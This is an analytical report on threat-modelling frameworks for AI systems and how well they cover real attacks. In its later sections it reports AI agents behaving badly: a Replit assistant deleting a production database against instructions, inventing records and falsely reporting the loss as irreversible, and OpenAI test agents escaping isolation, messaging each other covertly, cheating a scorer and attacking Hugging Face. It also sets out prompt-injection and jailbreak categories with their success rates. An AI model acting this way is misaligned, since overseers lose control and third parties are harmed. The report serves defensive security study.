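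The remedies are just as familiar. Dholakia and Jaff are separating the steps of the build, pinning the versions of its dependencies and replacing long-lived credentials with temporary ones. PyPI advises users to set a "cooldown", so that their installer ignores any package published in, say, the last three days. That would have kept out both malicious versions, because PyPI quarantined them within three hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that a new build system had released a clean version by 30 March. The team can test whether these particular faults have returned, but it could not test for prompt injection with the same certainty.

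Help Net Security attributes more of the attack to AI, reporting that an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw published the malicious packages and that anyone who installed them also got the bot. PyPI and Datadog Security Labs instead describe malware that steals credentials, and Datadog attributes the campaign to TeamPCP. The bot may have been responsible for the earlier theft from Trivy, because Help Net Security says it was exploiting misconfigured workflows in February. But even an attack carried out entirely by AI would have needed the same weaknesses in the build system.

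### What OWASP's 2026 report adds

Help Net Security opens its article on OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published on 3 June 2026, with an account of LiteLLM. The 2025 edition described plausible threats, while the new one records vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breaches.

It tracks 53 projects for building or running agents, of which 28 are coding agents. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* adds that the number of advisories appears tied to a project's adoption and community activity, not only its autonomy. A popular project may publish more advisories than an equally flawed one because more people examine its code. The totals also don't separate flaws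 by cause, such as prompt injection or path traversal, so they can't be used to determine which kind matters more.

OWASP also links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Teams have good reason to study a technique that can lead to so many kinds of failure. However, the mapping does not show how often prompt injection causes incidents, and the claim in Help Net Security's headline about "most" failures would need a count of incidents by cause. A similar mapping would make familiar faults look central too. Excess permissions, for example, could plausibly contribute to at least five of the ten categories: tool misuse, privilege abuse, unexpected code execution, cascading failures and rogue agents.

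The report argues that agents need more than stronger versions of traditional controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Ariel Fogel, who co-led the work, argues that agents act at machine speed, so monitoring and emergency stops have to work at that speed too. Agents do differ in this way from systems in which a person approves each step. But he also lists temporary credentials, which LiteLLM is adopting for an ordinary build system. If an organisation can't supervise an agent properly, OWASP lets it reduce the agent's permissions until existing controls are sufficient.

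The worry about attention is hard to test, because counts of flaws don't show how teams spend their time. But labels could lead companies to assign work to the wrong people. In slides from January 2026, John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's GenAI Security Project, lists supply chain risks under generative AI and privilege escalation under traditional security. A company that divided its work this way might ask its AI specialists to check a build system that its other engineers understand better.

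### The six STRIDE classes

STRIDE predates the AI catalogues by two decades, and finding where its six classes fail is a more practical way to see what the catalogues add. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Class | What carries over | What needs a new reading | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Forged senders and stolen login tokens | Text in a document that passes for the developer's instruction | A user who trusts a chatbot because it sounds expert |
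| Tampering | Altered packages, files and messages | Web pages written to poison a model, which nobody alters after collection | Honest mistakes in the training data |
| Repudiation | Missing or altered logs | A log that names the agent but not whose text prompted the action | A complete log that doesn't explain the model's choice |
| Information disclosure | An exposed database | Private text that a model memorised and repeats | A damaging claim about a person that the model invented |
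| Denial of service | Floods of traffic | One request that sets off hundreds of costly operations | A prompt but wrong answer |
| Elevation of privilege | A bug that gives an attacker an administrator's rights | An agent that uses its own valid rights for a stranger | Harmful advice to someone entitled to use the system |

Prompt injection has no row because it is a technique that can produce several of these threats. The hidden instruction in the bank's attachment is mistaken for a legitimate command (spoofing), uses the assistant's rights (elevation of privilege) and sends out other customers' records (information disclosure). SQL injection also spans several classes, so this limitation of STRIDE isn't specific to AI. But an analyst who doesn't know about prompt injection can still miss it, as Hernan and colleagues missed the replay attack at Fabrikam.

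Elevation of privilege changes less than it may seem to, because security engineers already know the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program misuses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. An attacker usually needs a bug or a badly designed interface to exploit an ordinary program this way, but may need only a persuasive sentence to exploit a language model.

Preventing repudiation requires more detailed logs when an agent is involved. At Fabrikam, a log of who changed the sales figures was enough. When an agent acts through a shared service account, the same log might record only that the account sent a payment. VPN Central reports advice to log tool calls, the agent's decisions and how authority passed from one party to another. The bank would also want to record which documents were in the model's input at the time, since one of them may have contained the instruction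 to pay.

Harmful output is the hardest case to classify. If a user gets around the owner's ban on certain answers, a team can reasonably call this elevation of privilege, because the user has obtained something the owner meant to withhold. But if the model insults a customer who asked a polite question, no one has attacked the system, and all six security properties are intact.

A 2025 incident at Replit involved both a risk that general application security covers and one that AI threat-modelling frameworks add. Help Net Security reports that a coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, invented thousands of records and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. There was no attacker. An ordinary permissions review could have prevented the deletion, and STRIDE would at least have led a team to consider the loss of the database.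 The false claim is misinformation, and it could have done further damage if the owner had believed it and not tried to restore the data.

A team could bring misinformation into STRIDE by defining integrity to include true answers, much as Mauri and Damiani defined availability to include useful ones. But the usual remedies for tampering, such as signatures and access control, don't prevent an intact model from giving a wrong answer. To stop its assistant quoting the wrong mortgage fee, the bank would do better to have the application check each figure against the current price list.

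## How much the frameworks cover when tested

Researchers can test what an AI-specific method adds by applying it to a real system and checking which threats it finds. The usual measure is coverage, the share of relevant threats that a catalogue or method identifies. The published tests are few and small, and in most of them the researchers have to rely on a list compiled by others to decide which threats are relevant.

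### Three methods and one firm's e-mail

For their July 2026 study, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, in June 2025 for methods to test. They found 337 candidates, narrowed these to 137 by screening titles and abstracts, and kept eight after reading the full texts. They included only work from established software-engineering and security venues, and MAESTRO is not among the eight.

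The researchers chose three methods for generative AI. The AI-as-a-Service framework (AIaaS) lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets, ADMIn sorts attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input, and ThreatFinderAI uses a labelled diagram to look up threats.

The test system belongs to a small or medium-sized firm and resembles the bank's e-mail assistant. It reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments, combines them with stored records, and produces market reports for each customer. The diagram has 10 processes, seven data stores, 27 flows and two external parties, so STRIDE per element would generate 166 questions. The researchers analysed only the processes that generative AI assists and the 11 flows into and out of them. They count three such processes when they describe the system but analyse four.

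They then compared the results with OWASP's 2025 Top 10 for language-model applications. The category for vector and embedding weaknesses did not apply to this system, which left nine.

| OWASP category (2025) | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
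| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Categories reached** | **3 of 9** | **4 of 9** | **4 of 9** |

A team that used all three methods would still cover only four categories, because AIaaS and ADMIn covered no category that ThreatFinderAI missed. Two of the five categories they would miss, excessive agency and supply chain, rank third and fourth on OWASP's 2026 list.

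Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support, although it ties with ADMIn on the number of categories. It leads because it found threats in more places. When each process or flow is counted separately under each category, ThreatFinderAI has 21 entries, ADMIn has 18 and AIaaS has 15.

The lower score for AIaaS depends partly on how strictly threat names are matched. AIaaS includes evasion attacks, in which an outsider manipulates an input to change the model's behaviour, and these could have been counted as prompt injection. The researchers left a category blank whenever the match was unclear. Under a looser rule, all three methods would have scored four.

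The supply-chain gap has a clearer cause. None of the three methods has symbols or threat entries for things like third-party machine-learning libraries and container images. ThreatFinderAI can search ATLAS, which records supply-chain attacks, but it starts its search from what is on the diagram, so it can't look up attacks on a library that the diagram can't show.

### The view from the development team

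Seven members of the firm's development team read a report on the results and rated each method on seven points, such as whether it found important threats and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on all seven points. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology, such as staff relying too heavily on the model's output.

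The developers considered prompt injection, poisoning and information disclosure the most valuable findings. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. ADMIn seemed less relevant to them, probably because one of its three targets is the model and the firm rents its models. To adopt any of the methods, they wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to their existing ticketing system.

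These opinions are useful for deciding how to package a method, but they are weak evidence about which method finds more threats, because the developers had not used any of the three. The report they read also included the comparison with OWASP's list, so their ratings are not an independent check on that comparison.

The study has other limits, most of which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues acknowledge. It covers one system, the methods require different inputs, and the researchers had to translate each method's threats into OWASP's terms. They also didn't run ordinary STRIDE on the same diagram as a baseline, so the results can't show how much the AI-specific methods improve on it.

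### LINDDUN's second case

After the human resources chatbot, Liao and colleagues tested their privacy framework on a system they had not used to build it, a personal assistant made of several agents. The assistant runs partly on a phone or laptop and partly in the cloud. It can book travel, order food and write messages, and it stores facts about its user. Three analysts drew the diagram and listed threats with the new framework, and two industry practitioners reviewed the list.

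Liao and colleagues found 98 privacy threats. Nine fit characteristics they had added to LINDDUN for generative AI, and the other 89 fit existing ones. No threat required another new characteristic. The researchers take this as a sign that the framework is general enough, and they see the small share of new threats as support for extending LINDDUN instead of starting afresh.

The second conclusion is better supported. If nine threats in ten fit the old categories, a wholly new framework would mostly have repeated them. But the analysts may have found no new characteristics because they stopped seeing threats outside the categories they were using. Everyone who took part was directly involved in the study, and nobody outside it checked for missed threats. The analysts also left out interactions they had already covered in the chatbot case and ran no attacks, so the 98 threats are informed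 judgements about what could happen.

A comparison with the original LINDDUN would have been more revealing. If a separate team had used it on the same assistant and found only 89 of the 98 threats, that would suggest the new characteristics explained the difference. The assistant can no longer provide a fresh test of the framework, because Liao and colleagues based 36 further examples in their knowledge base on it.

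### From 80% to 15%

In the later of the two papers called *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) ran attacks on a chatbot they had built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, in an isolated environment. The chatbot answered questions about an invented company's products and took in customers' e-mails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each one three times. They counted an attack as successful if the model strayed from its job, revealed its system prompt or produced forbidden content.

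They then changed the application to remove markup, such as formatting tags, from retrieved documents and to wrap each e-mail in tags that marked the start and end of the outside text for the model. The share of successful attacks fell from 80% to 15%.

| Type of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Instructions split into harmless-looking pieces | 90% | 20% |
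| Manipulated context | 80% | 15% |
| Escalating role play | 85% | 20% |
| Injection through retrieved documents | 75% | 10% |

The fall is large enough that the changes probably helped against these prompts, but the exact figures are less certain. Ten prompts run three times give 30 trials, and 85% of 30 is 25.5, which isn't a whole number of successes, so the rates are probably rounded. If we treat the 50 prompts as independent, a result of 15% is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 25%.

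It is also unclear why direct jailbreaks became so much rarer. Both changes concern retrieved text, but a direct jailbreak is normally in the user's message. The rewritten system prompt may have contained other instructions that the paper doesn't describe.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't describe adapting the attacks to the new defence. An attacker who knew about the tags could forge a closing tag in the e-mail. Even rewording an attack can change whether a defence stops it. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat* (2026) compares how often defences stop an attack in its original wording and in paraphrase, and its title describes the coverage as brittle. Even without adapting, an attacker who succeeds 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

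The experiment tests the two defences more than it tests the threat-modelling framework. All 50 attacks use text to try to make the model disobey, which mostly concerns one of the framework's six classes, "alignment bypass". None involves poisoning, reconstructing training data or exhausting resources. The framework did direct attention to the e-mails, but an engineer using only OWASP's list might have looked there too.

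| Test | Systems in the test | Attacks run | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues | One firm's working system | None | Not applicable |
| Liao and colleagues | One multi-agent assistant | None | Not applicable |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | One chatbot in a test environment | 50 prompts, three times each | None described |

### Why agreement is not completeness

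ThreatFinderAI's coverage of four of OWASP's nine categories shows how far its output agrees with OWASP's list. Measuring its completeness would require knowing all the threats to that firm's system. OWASP's list is a selection of ten broad risks, chosen largely by vote, and was never meant to contain all of those threats.

The score can therefore be too low or too high. A method loses marks for missing a category that hardly matters to the firm, and gains none for finding a serious threat that OWASP left out. If the method and the list both miss the same threat, the score won't show it. Methods tend to draw on the same sources as the lists used to judge them. ThreatFinderAI, for instance, can take its threats from the AI Exchange, which is another OWASP project.

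In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic security work scored highest, at 65.3%. They produced the threats by having a generative model reason about a technical description of such systems. The model proposed about 1,700 candidates, which one certified professional checked in a first round of review. The prompts asked the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, so covering those familiar threats adds little to a framework's score.

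Nguyen and colleagues report that OWASP's framework covers 65.3% overall, but that no framework covers a majority of any of their nine categories. These results seem contradictory, but they are consistent if the percentage is an average score of 1.96 divided by a maximum of 3. On a scale from 1 to 3, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%, and OWASP's would be 48% of the way from no coverage to full coverage.

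Attack tests have the same weakness, because they only cover the attacks that somebody includes. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted attacks from 932 security studies into a grid of four targets and six techniques. Three of the main public test sets, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, covered at most six of the grid's 24 cells. None of the six sets they examined tests for service disruption, although researchers have published attacks that can overload a system by multiplying the text its model processes by 46.

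The grid is also a list, so it can contain only attacks that its makers found or thought of. Its advantage is that most of its entries come from published attacks, so any entry the test sets miss is likely to be an attack that somebody has made work.

### What an independent measure would need

A better test would compare a threat model with facts about the system that the modellers didn't choose. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) describes a protocol for doing this. Researchers model the threats to two applications with deliberate flaws, then check how many of those flaws the threat model covers. They use the protocol to compare Microsoft's threat-modelling tool with ThreMoLIA, a method in which a language model helps write the threat model.

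Planting known flaws in a test application makes it possible to calculate what share of them a framework finds, but it limits the test to flaws somebody has already thought of. ThreMoLIA has a further problem because its language model's training data may include descriptions of publicly available test applications. Real incidents can involve flaws nobody thought to plant, but to test the framework fairly, they must have happened after the catalogue was finished and, if a language model is used, after its training ended.

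The number of incidents is growing. According to The Decoder, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has documented 44 cases in which AI companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results. The researchers would give analysts a description of each system as it was before the incident, without saying what went wrong, and ask for a threat model.

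They would then have to count both missed and false threats. The standard measures are

recall = threats correctly found ÷ all the threats that were there to find

precision = threats correctly found ÷ all the threats the analyst listed.

Suppose a test uses 20 incidents. Team A lists 200 threats and anticipates 16 of the incidents, while Team B lists 40 and anticipates 14. Team A looks slightly better by this measure. But if independent reviewers reject 120 of Team A's threats and four of Team B's as impossible on that system, Team A's precision is 40% and Team B's is 90%. Most firms would prefer Team B's list. The reviewers are necessary because a threat that hasn't happened yet may still be possible.

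In *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019), a study of ordinary software, people who checked designs against written guidelines had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 50.4%. Nearly all the flaws they reported were real, but they missed about half of the flaws present. The paper notes similar results for STRIDE, so the gaps in AI threat-modelling methods may come partly from the difficulty of manual analysis.

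Using several analysts matters because two competent teams can produce quite different lists of threats. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) had one team use STRIDE and another use a variant, eSTRIDE, on the same industrial system. The STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13, but only six were on both lists. The STRIDE team missed four of the eight high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team found.

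The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. The eSTRIDE team found six of the STRIDE team's 12 threats, or half. If the 13 threats it found were also half of all the threats, there were 26 in total. Together the teams found 19 (12 + 13 − 6), which leaves about seven that neither noticed.

The estimate assumes that the two teams' findings are independent. Both teams are likely to list obvious threats and miss obscure ones, which would make the true number of missed threats higher than estimated. However, the STRIDE team described another 15 threats too vaguely to assess, and some of these may have matched the other team's. The bank would still learn more from a rough estimate like this than from the number of OWASP categories it has ticked.

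Somebody without a stake in the result should also decide what counts as a miss. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat* sensibly fixed the expected outcomes before testing a scanner for language-model applications. The scanner raised no false alarms but missed three attacks, for a recall of 75%. The paper argues that these misses are not really errors, because the attacks did not get through. That may well be right, but the argument would be more convincing if it came from an outside judge.

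### When the system is the attacker

An incident from July 2026 would make a good test case for catalogues written before then. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and the models ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and, for these tasks, from the internet, but some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

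*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account of the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared service for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as set and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

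Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their general findings are therefore more reliable than any individual count.

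OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a similar account. It describes actions "that no human directed" and names four causes in the models' behaviour: cheating to score well, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (the model's goals and conduct) as of security.

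For Hugging Face, this was an attack from outside. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company caught an autonomous agent in its systems and disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. A threat model for Hugging Face did not need a special category for this attack, because the defences against a stolen password are the same whether a person or an AI agent uses it.

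OpenAI's threat model would have needed to treat its own agents as possible attackers. The table compares how well the catalogues provide for that.

| Catalogue | Where it could record the agents' conduct | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Under its techniques, with the agents as "the adversary" | Whether a team would think of casting its own system in that role |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Excessive agency | Access that the agents obtained for themselves, beyond what the owner gave them |
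| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Rogue agents | What a particular agent could reach, which the team has to work out |
| SAIF | Rogue actions, which include unintended actions with no attacker | How the actions of many agents add up |
| MAESTRO | Threats between agents, such as collusion | Channels between agents that nobody drew |
| LINDDUN for generative AI | An agent that exposes data voluntarily or through a malfunction | Harm other than to privacy |
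| STRIDE-AI (2026) | No suitable class | The whole case |

OWASP's agentic list and SAIF come closest, since both have an entry for an agent that does something its owner did not want. ATLAS is more useful for describing the break-in than for predicting it. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks and for gaps in its coverage of agent coordination. Both criticisms apply here, although Cisco has a framework of its own.

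Finding a category for an incident is much easier after reading about it, so a fair test would be whether a team with the December 2025 agentic list could have foreseen this one in June 2026. The list's "Rogue agents" category might have produced only a general warning. AWS's format for writing threats would have required more detail: an agent that can't solve its task, and can write to a service that other agents use, exchanges messages with them and joins them in attacking an outside company, which exposes that company's data.

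That sentence suggests several controls. OpenAI could give each agent a separate copy of the service, or alert staff when an agent writes anything there that is unrelated to installing software. It could also remove impossible tasks, or let an agent report that it is stuck without losing marks. The last two would probably have helped a good deal, because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An analyst who considered only permissions would be unlikely to suggest changing how the test is marked.

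The incident also qualifies the case for enforcing limits in ordinary program code, because the agents looked for flaws in the software behind the checks and found some that nobody knew about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's response includes stricter requirements for the models' conduct and more monitoring of their reasoning, as well as tighter isolation.

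Strict limits on which records an e-mail assistant can access and whom it can e-mail remain the best protection for a bank, since its assistant isn't spending days on hacking problems with its safeguards reduced. A developer that tests agents for hacking skill should include the trust boundary around the test environment in its threat model as something the agent may attack.

Such an entry would also tell staff how to respond to early signs. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication was. The evaluations resumed once engineers had rebuilt the shared service.

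## Keeping the catalogues current

Other teams can learn from the attack on Hugging Face if somebody adds it to a catalogue and those teams use an edition that includes it. Either step can take months.

### How an entry gets in

Anyone can send the ATLAS team a case study, comment on a technique, or report an incident to a dedicated MITRE database. According to a copy of MITRE's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the ATLAS website checks each uploaded case study against a fixed format. MITRE's staff match an attack's steps to techniques, add any missing techniques, and look for mitigations.

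A finished entry then waits for the next release. MITRE's archive lists updates in 18 months between June 2021 and October 2025, with gaps of one to seven months. An entry finished on a random day would have waited about two months on average, or longer if some updates changed only the website. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, which should cut the average wait to about two weeks. Neither figure includes the time MITRE takes to review a proposal.

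Cunningham and Dotter also mention the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, which appears to be the OpenClaw investigation. MITRE dates the four OpenClaw attacks to between 25 January and 3 February 2026. It published its analysis six days later, on 9 February, with four case studies and seven new techniques. MITRE describes the techniques as unique to OpenClaw, so a team using a different agent has to judge whether they apply.

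OWASP revises its whole Top 10 for language models at once, in editions dated 2023, 2025 and 2026. A risk that emerges just after publication may not be listed for a year or more. OWASP can publish a separate document in the meantime, as it did for agents in December 2025, but teams then have two lists to follow. Because the list is limited to ten entries, OWASP also has to drop or widen one to include a new risk, whereas MITRE can add a technique.

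### How fast ATLAS has grown

The table shows the size of ATLAS at five points. The first two rows come from MITRE's release notes. The third comes from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log, and the fourth from ThreatConnect's *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes* (2026). The last combines MITRE's data file with a count of case studies by CyberDefenders. A dash means these sources give no figure.

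| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0, June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 5.5.0, between February and May 2026 | 16 | 97 | 58 | – | – |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | 101 | – | – | 57 |

Releases are monthly, so the May edition is unlikely to be the newest. In August 2026, the training organisation EC-Council still put the number of case studies at 57, and it also counted 35 mitigations and 170 techniques. The technique count probably includes sub-techniques.

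ATLAS gained 36 techniques in the 51 months to September 2025, or about 0.7 a month. It gained another 35 in the next eight months, or 4.4 a month, roughly six times as fast. Its compound growth rate rose from about 20% a year to about 89%. The number of new case studies rose from 0.4 a month to three.

Projecting the 89% forward would be unwise. Eighteen of the 35 new techniques arrived by November 2025, and the pace after that was just under three a month. The totals also reflect how much work MITRE and its contributors do, since splitting one technique into two raises the count without any new attack. The number of tactics has hardly changed, which suggests that attackers' goals are fairly stable even though their methods multiply.

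More frequent catalogue updates help only the people who receive them. ThreatConnect, which sells threat-intelligence software, announced in July 2026 that it had updated its tool from ATLAS 4.9.1 to 5.5.0. Until then, the tool's ATLAS data had lacked the agent techniques that MITRE published in September 2025. Version 5.5.0 was itself out of date by the time of the announcement, because MITRE had released version 2026.05 in May.

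### When LLM03 changes its meaning

Excessive agency was LLM06 in OWASP's 2025 list and is LLM03 in the 2026 list. LLM03 used to be supply chain, which is now LLM04. Only the top two entries kept their numbers. All ten numbers are still in use, so software that looks up an outdated number returns the wrong entry without warning.

Suppose the bank tested its e-mail assistant in February 2026 and recorded "LLM03: passed" and "LLM06: failed". The first result meant that its suppliers were in order, and the second that the assistant could send mail to any address. In November, an auditor who has only the new list would conclude that the bank has excessive agency under control but has a problem with unbounded consumption. The bank might then set a spending limit and leave the mail tool unchanged. The same error can affect a crosswalk that ties controls to "LLM06" or a chart that compares LLM06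 findings across years.

Vectra AI's page seems to mix current and outdated material. It covers ATLAS updates up to February 2026, but its crosswalk maps data poisoning to LLM03, supply chain to LLM05 and model theft to LLM10. These numbers fit neither the 2025 list nor the 2026 one, and probably come from the 2023 edition. The page also uses the name "LLM Plugin Compromise", which MITRE replaced in September 2025.

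Writing the year with the number, as OWASP does in LLM03:2026, prevents this confusion, but it doesn't make old test results valid for the new entry. Improper output handling moved from LLM05:2025 to LLM10:2026 and now includes terminal control codes and links that load automatically, so if the bank passed the old test, it has tested only part of the new entry. A useful translation table would therefore mark each pair of entries as unchanged, widened, narrowed, split or merged.

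### How ATT&CK handles change

MITRE has had more practice updating ATT&CK. According to its *Version History*, MITRE has released a new edition every April and October since October 2020. Each edition raises the main version number, while corrections raise the number after the point. Old editions of the website stay online, so a reader can check what an identifier meant when somebody used it.

Individual entries have version numbers too, and each release comes with a human-readable change log and a machine-readable one. MITRE's detailed log shows the old and new wording side by side. MITRE records changes to the structure of the data separately, and its *Archived Changelog* lists none for the three releases from April 2024 to April 2025, so a program that could read one of those editions could read the next.

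The release notes for April 2026 distinguish three ways in which MITRE removes an entry:

- It **revokes** an entry when another one replaces it, and names the replacement. "Default Credentials", for example, gave way to a sub-technique of "Insecure Credentials".
- It **deprecates** an entry that is no longer in use and has no replacement.
- It **deletes** an entry by taking it out of the data altogether.

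With this information, a program can follow a revoked entry to its replacement and flag a deprecated one for human review. A deprecated technique may still be a threat. In October 2026, MITRE restored a technique, last included in version 11 four years earlier, for delivering malicious apps to phones.

Even with these rules, the April 2026 release caused the same kind of confusion as OWASP's renumbering. When MITRE split defence evasion into stealth and defence impairment, it gave stealth the old tactic's identifier, TA0005. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security software, explains that each stored alert keeps its original tactic number. A search for TA0005 can therefore return old alerts about every kind of defence evasion mixed with new ones about stealth alone.

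Elastic updates the detection rules it supplies, but customers have to revise their own. For many of these rules, they must decide whether the detected behaviour hides from a defence or disables it. MITRE made the move easier by explaining the split a month in advance. It also published a mapping from the old entries to the new ones in two machine-readable formats, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). ATLAS may have a related problem, because its own defence evasion tactic refers to the ATT&CK one. Unless MITRE has changed that link, it now leads only to the stealth tactic.

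ATLAS already has several of the same safeguards, including permanent identifiers, a change log and a machine-readable file. MITRE's ATLAS projects also include a copy of ATT&CK Sync, a tool that helps organisations adopt new ATT&CK versions. ATLAS has switched from version numbers such as 5.5.0 to dates such as 2026.05, which show how old an edition is but not whether it changed a few words or reorganised the matrix.

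### Do crosswalks save work?

The catalogues overlap a good deal, and their number keeps growing. In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had taken on an Agent Control Standard, which joins the AI Exchange, COMPASS and its two Top 10 lists. It also announced a Framework Crosswalk, an open resource that links its guidance to other organisations' frameworks.

Linking every catalogue to one central list takes less work than comparing every pair. Ten catalogues form 45 pairs, but OWASP needs only nine tables to link its LLM list to nine other frameworks. However, renumbering the central list affects all nine tables at once. The other frameworks change too, and monthly ATLAS releases alone could require 12 checks a year.

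Whoever maintains a crosswalk should first look for entries with a new number or a narrower meaning, because these changes can make existing rows wrong. New ATLAS techniques are less urgent, since they leave the crosswalk incomplete but its existing rows correct.

Matches made through a central list are also imprecise. Two frameworks may both link to the entry for excessive agency, one because it limits an agent's tools and the other because it requires a person to approve payments. A company with one of these controls does not necessarily have the other.

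A crosswalk can help a team merge duplicate threats in its own records, but it doesn't reduce the number of catalogues, and it becomes one more document to maintain. Before relying on one, the team should check that it names the edition of each catalogue it maps. Software can flag links to identifiers that no longer exist, but it would not catch the change to LLM03, which is still a valid identifier.

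### A standard that took four years

ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on security threats to AI systems, has developed more slowly. Work on it began in 2022 (ISO27001security, *ISO/IEC 27090*). Germany's standards body, DIN, lists 9 July 2025 as the end of public consultation on the draft (*ISO/IEC DIS 27090*, 2025). Serbia's standards body, ISS, dates the final draft to 12 March 2026 (*ISO/IEC FDIS 27090*, 2026) and publication to 14 October 2026 (*ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026).

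The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, explaining what the threat is, what damage it can do, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps attacks to lifecycle stages and assets. ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks that concern the system's owner, and largely neglecting accidents, insiders and harm to other people. ATLAS also largely neglects accidents.

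The slow process does have advantages. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* puts the usual time for an ISO standard at three years or more, with much of the effort going into getting everyone involved to agree. The best standards then win wide acceptance and stabilise a market. The bank could name ISO/IEC 27090:2026 in a five-year contract with its supplier, and both sides would know which text applied. If the contract referred to "the current edition of ATLAS", its terms could change every month.

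The standard's stated aim is to provide information, so a supplier that claims to follow it has not necessarily passed any test. Unlike ATLAS and the OWASP lists, it isn't free, and DIN charged at least €74.40 even for the draft. It makes sense for the bank to use the standard for contracts and ATLAS to keep up with new attacks.

### Who writes the catalogues and who pays

MITRE has several sponsors and draws on the work of outside companies. The 16 organisations that contributed to its Secure AI project include security firms such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, but also five banks, which buy security products and have no obvious reason to exaggerate a threat. OWASP depends on volunteers and sponsors. In September 2026 it announced F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors. Neither organisation's announcement gives the sums involved.

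Security companies have knowledge that the catalogues need, because they investigate attacks on many customers and employ people to look for new attacks. Without contributions from Zenity and HiddenLayer, ATLAS would probably cover agents less well.

Some companies that contribute to the catalogues also have a commercial interest in what they include. Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, helped write the agent techniques in ATLAS, and its co-founder welcomed the OWASP list's high ranking of excessive agency in the press release for the list. Zenity benefits from both the techniques and the ranking. OWASP also runs a directory of AI security products, so a reader can go from its description of a risk to a list of companies that offer to deal with it.

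Commercial bias is most likely to affect what the catalogues leave out, because a vendor has more reason to submit an attack that its product stops than one that customers can prevent for free. The inclusion of excessive agency is weak evidence of such bias. The risk also ranks high in the incident record, and the advice on it includes removing tools and permissions that an assistant doesn't need, which may cost very little.

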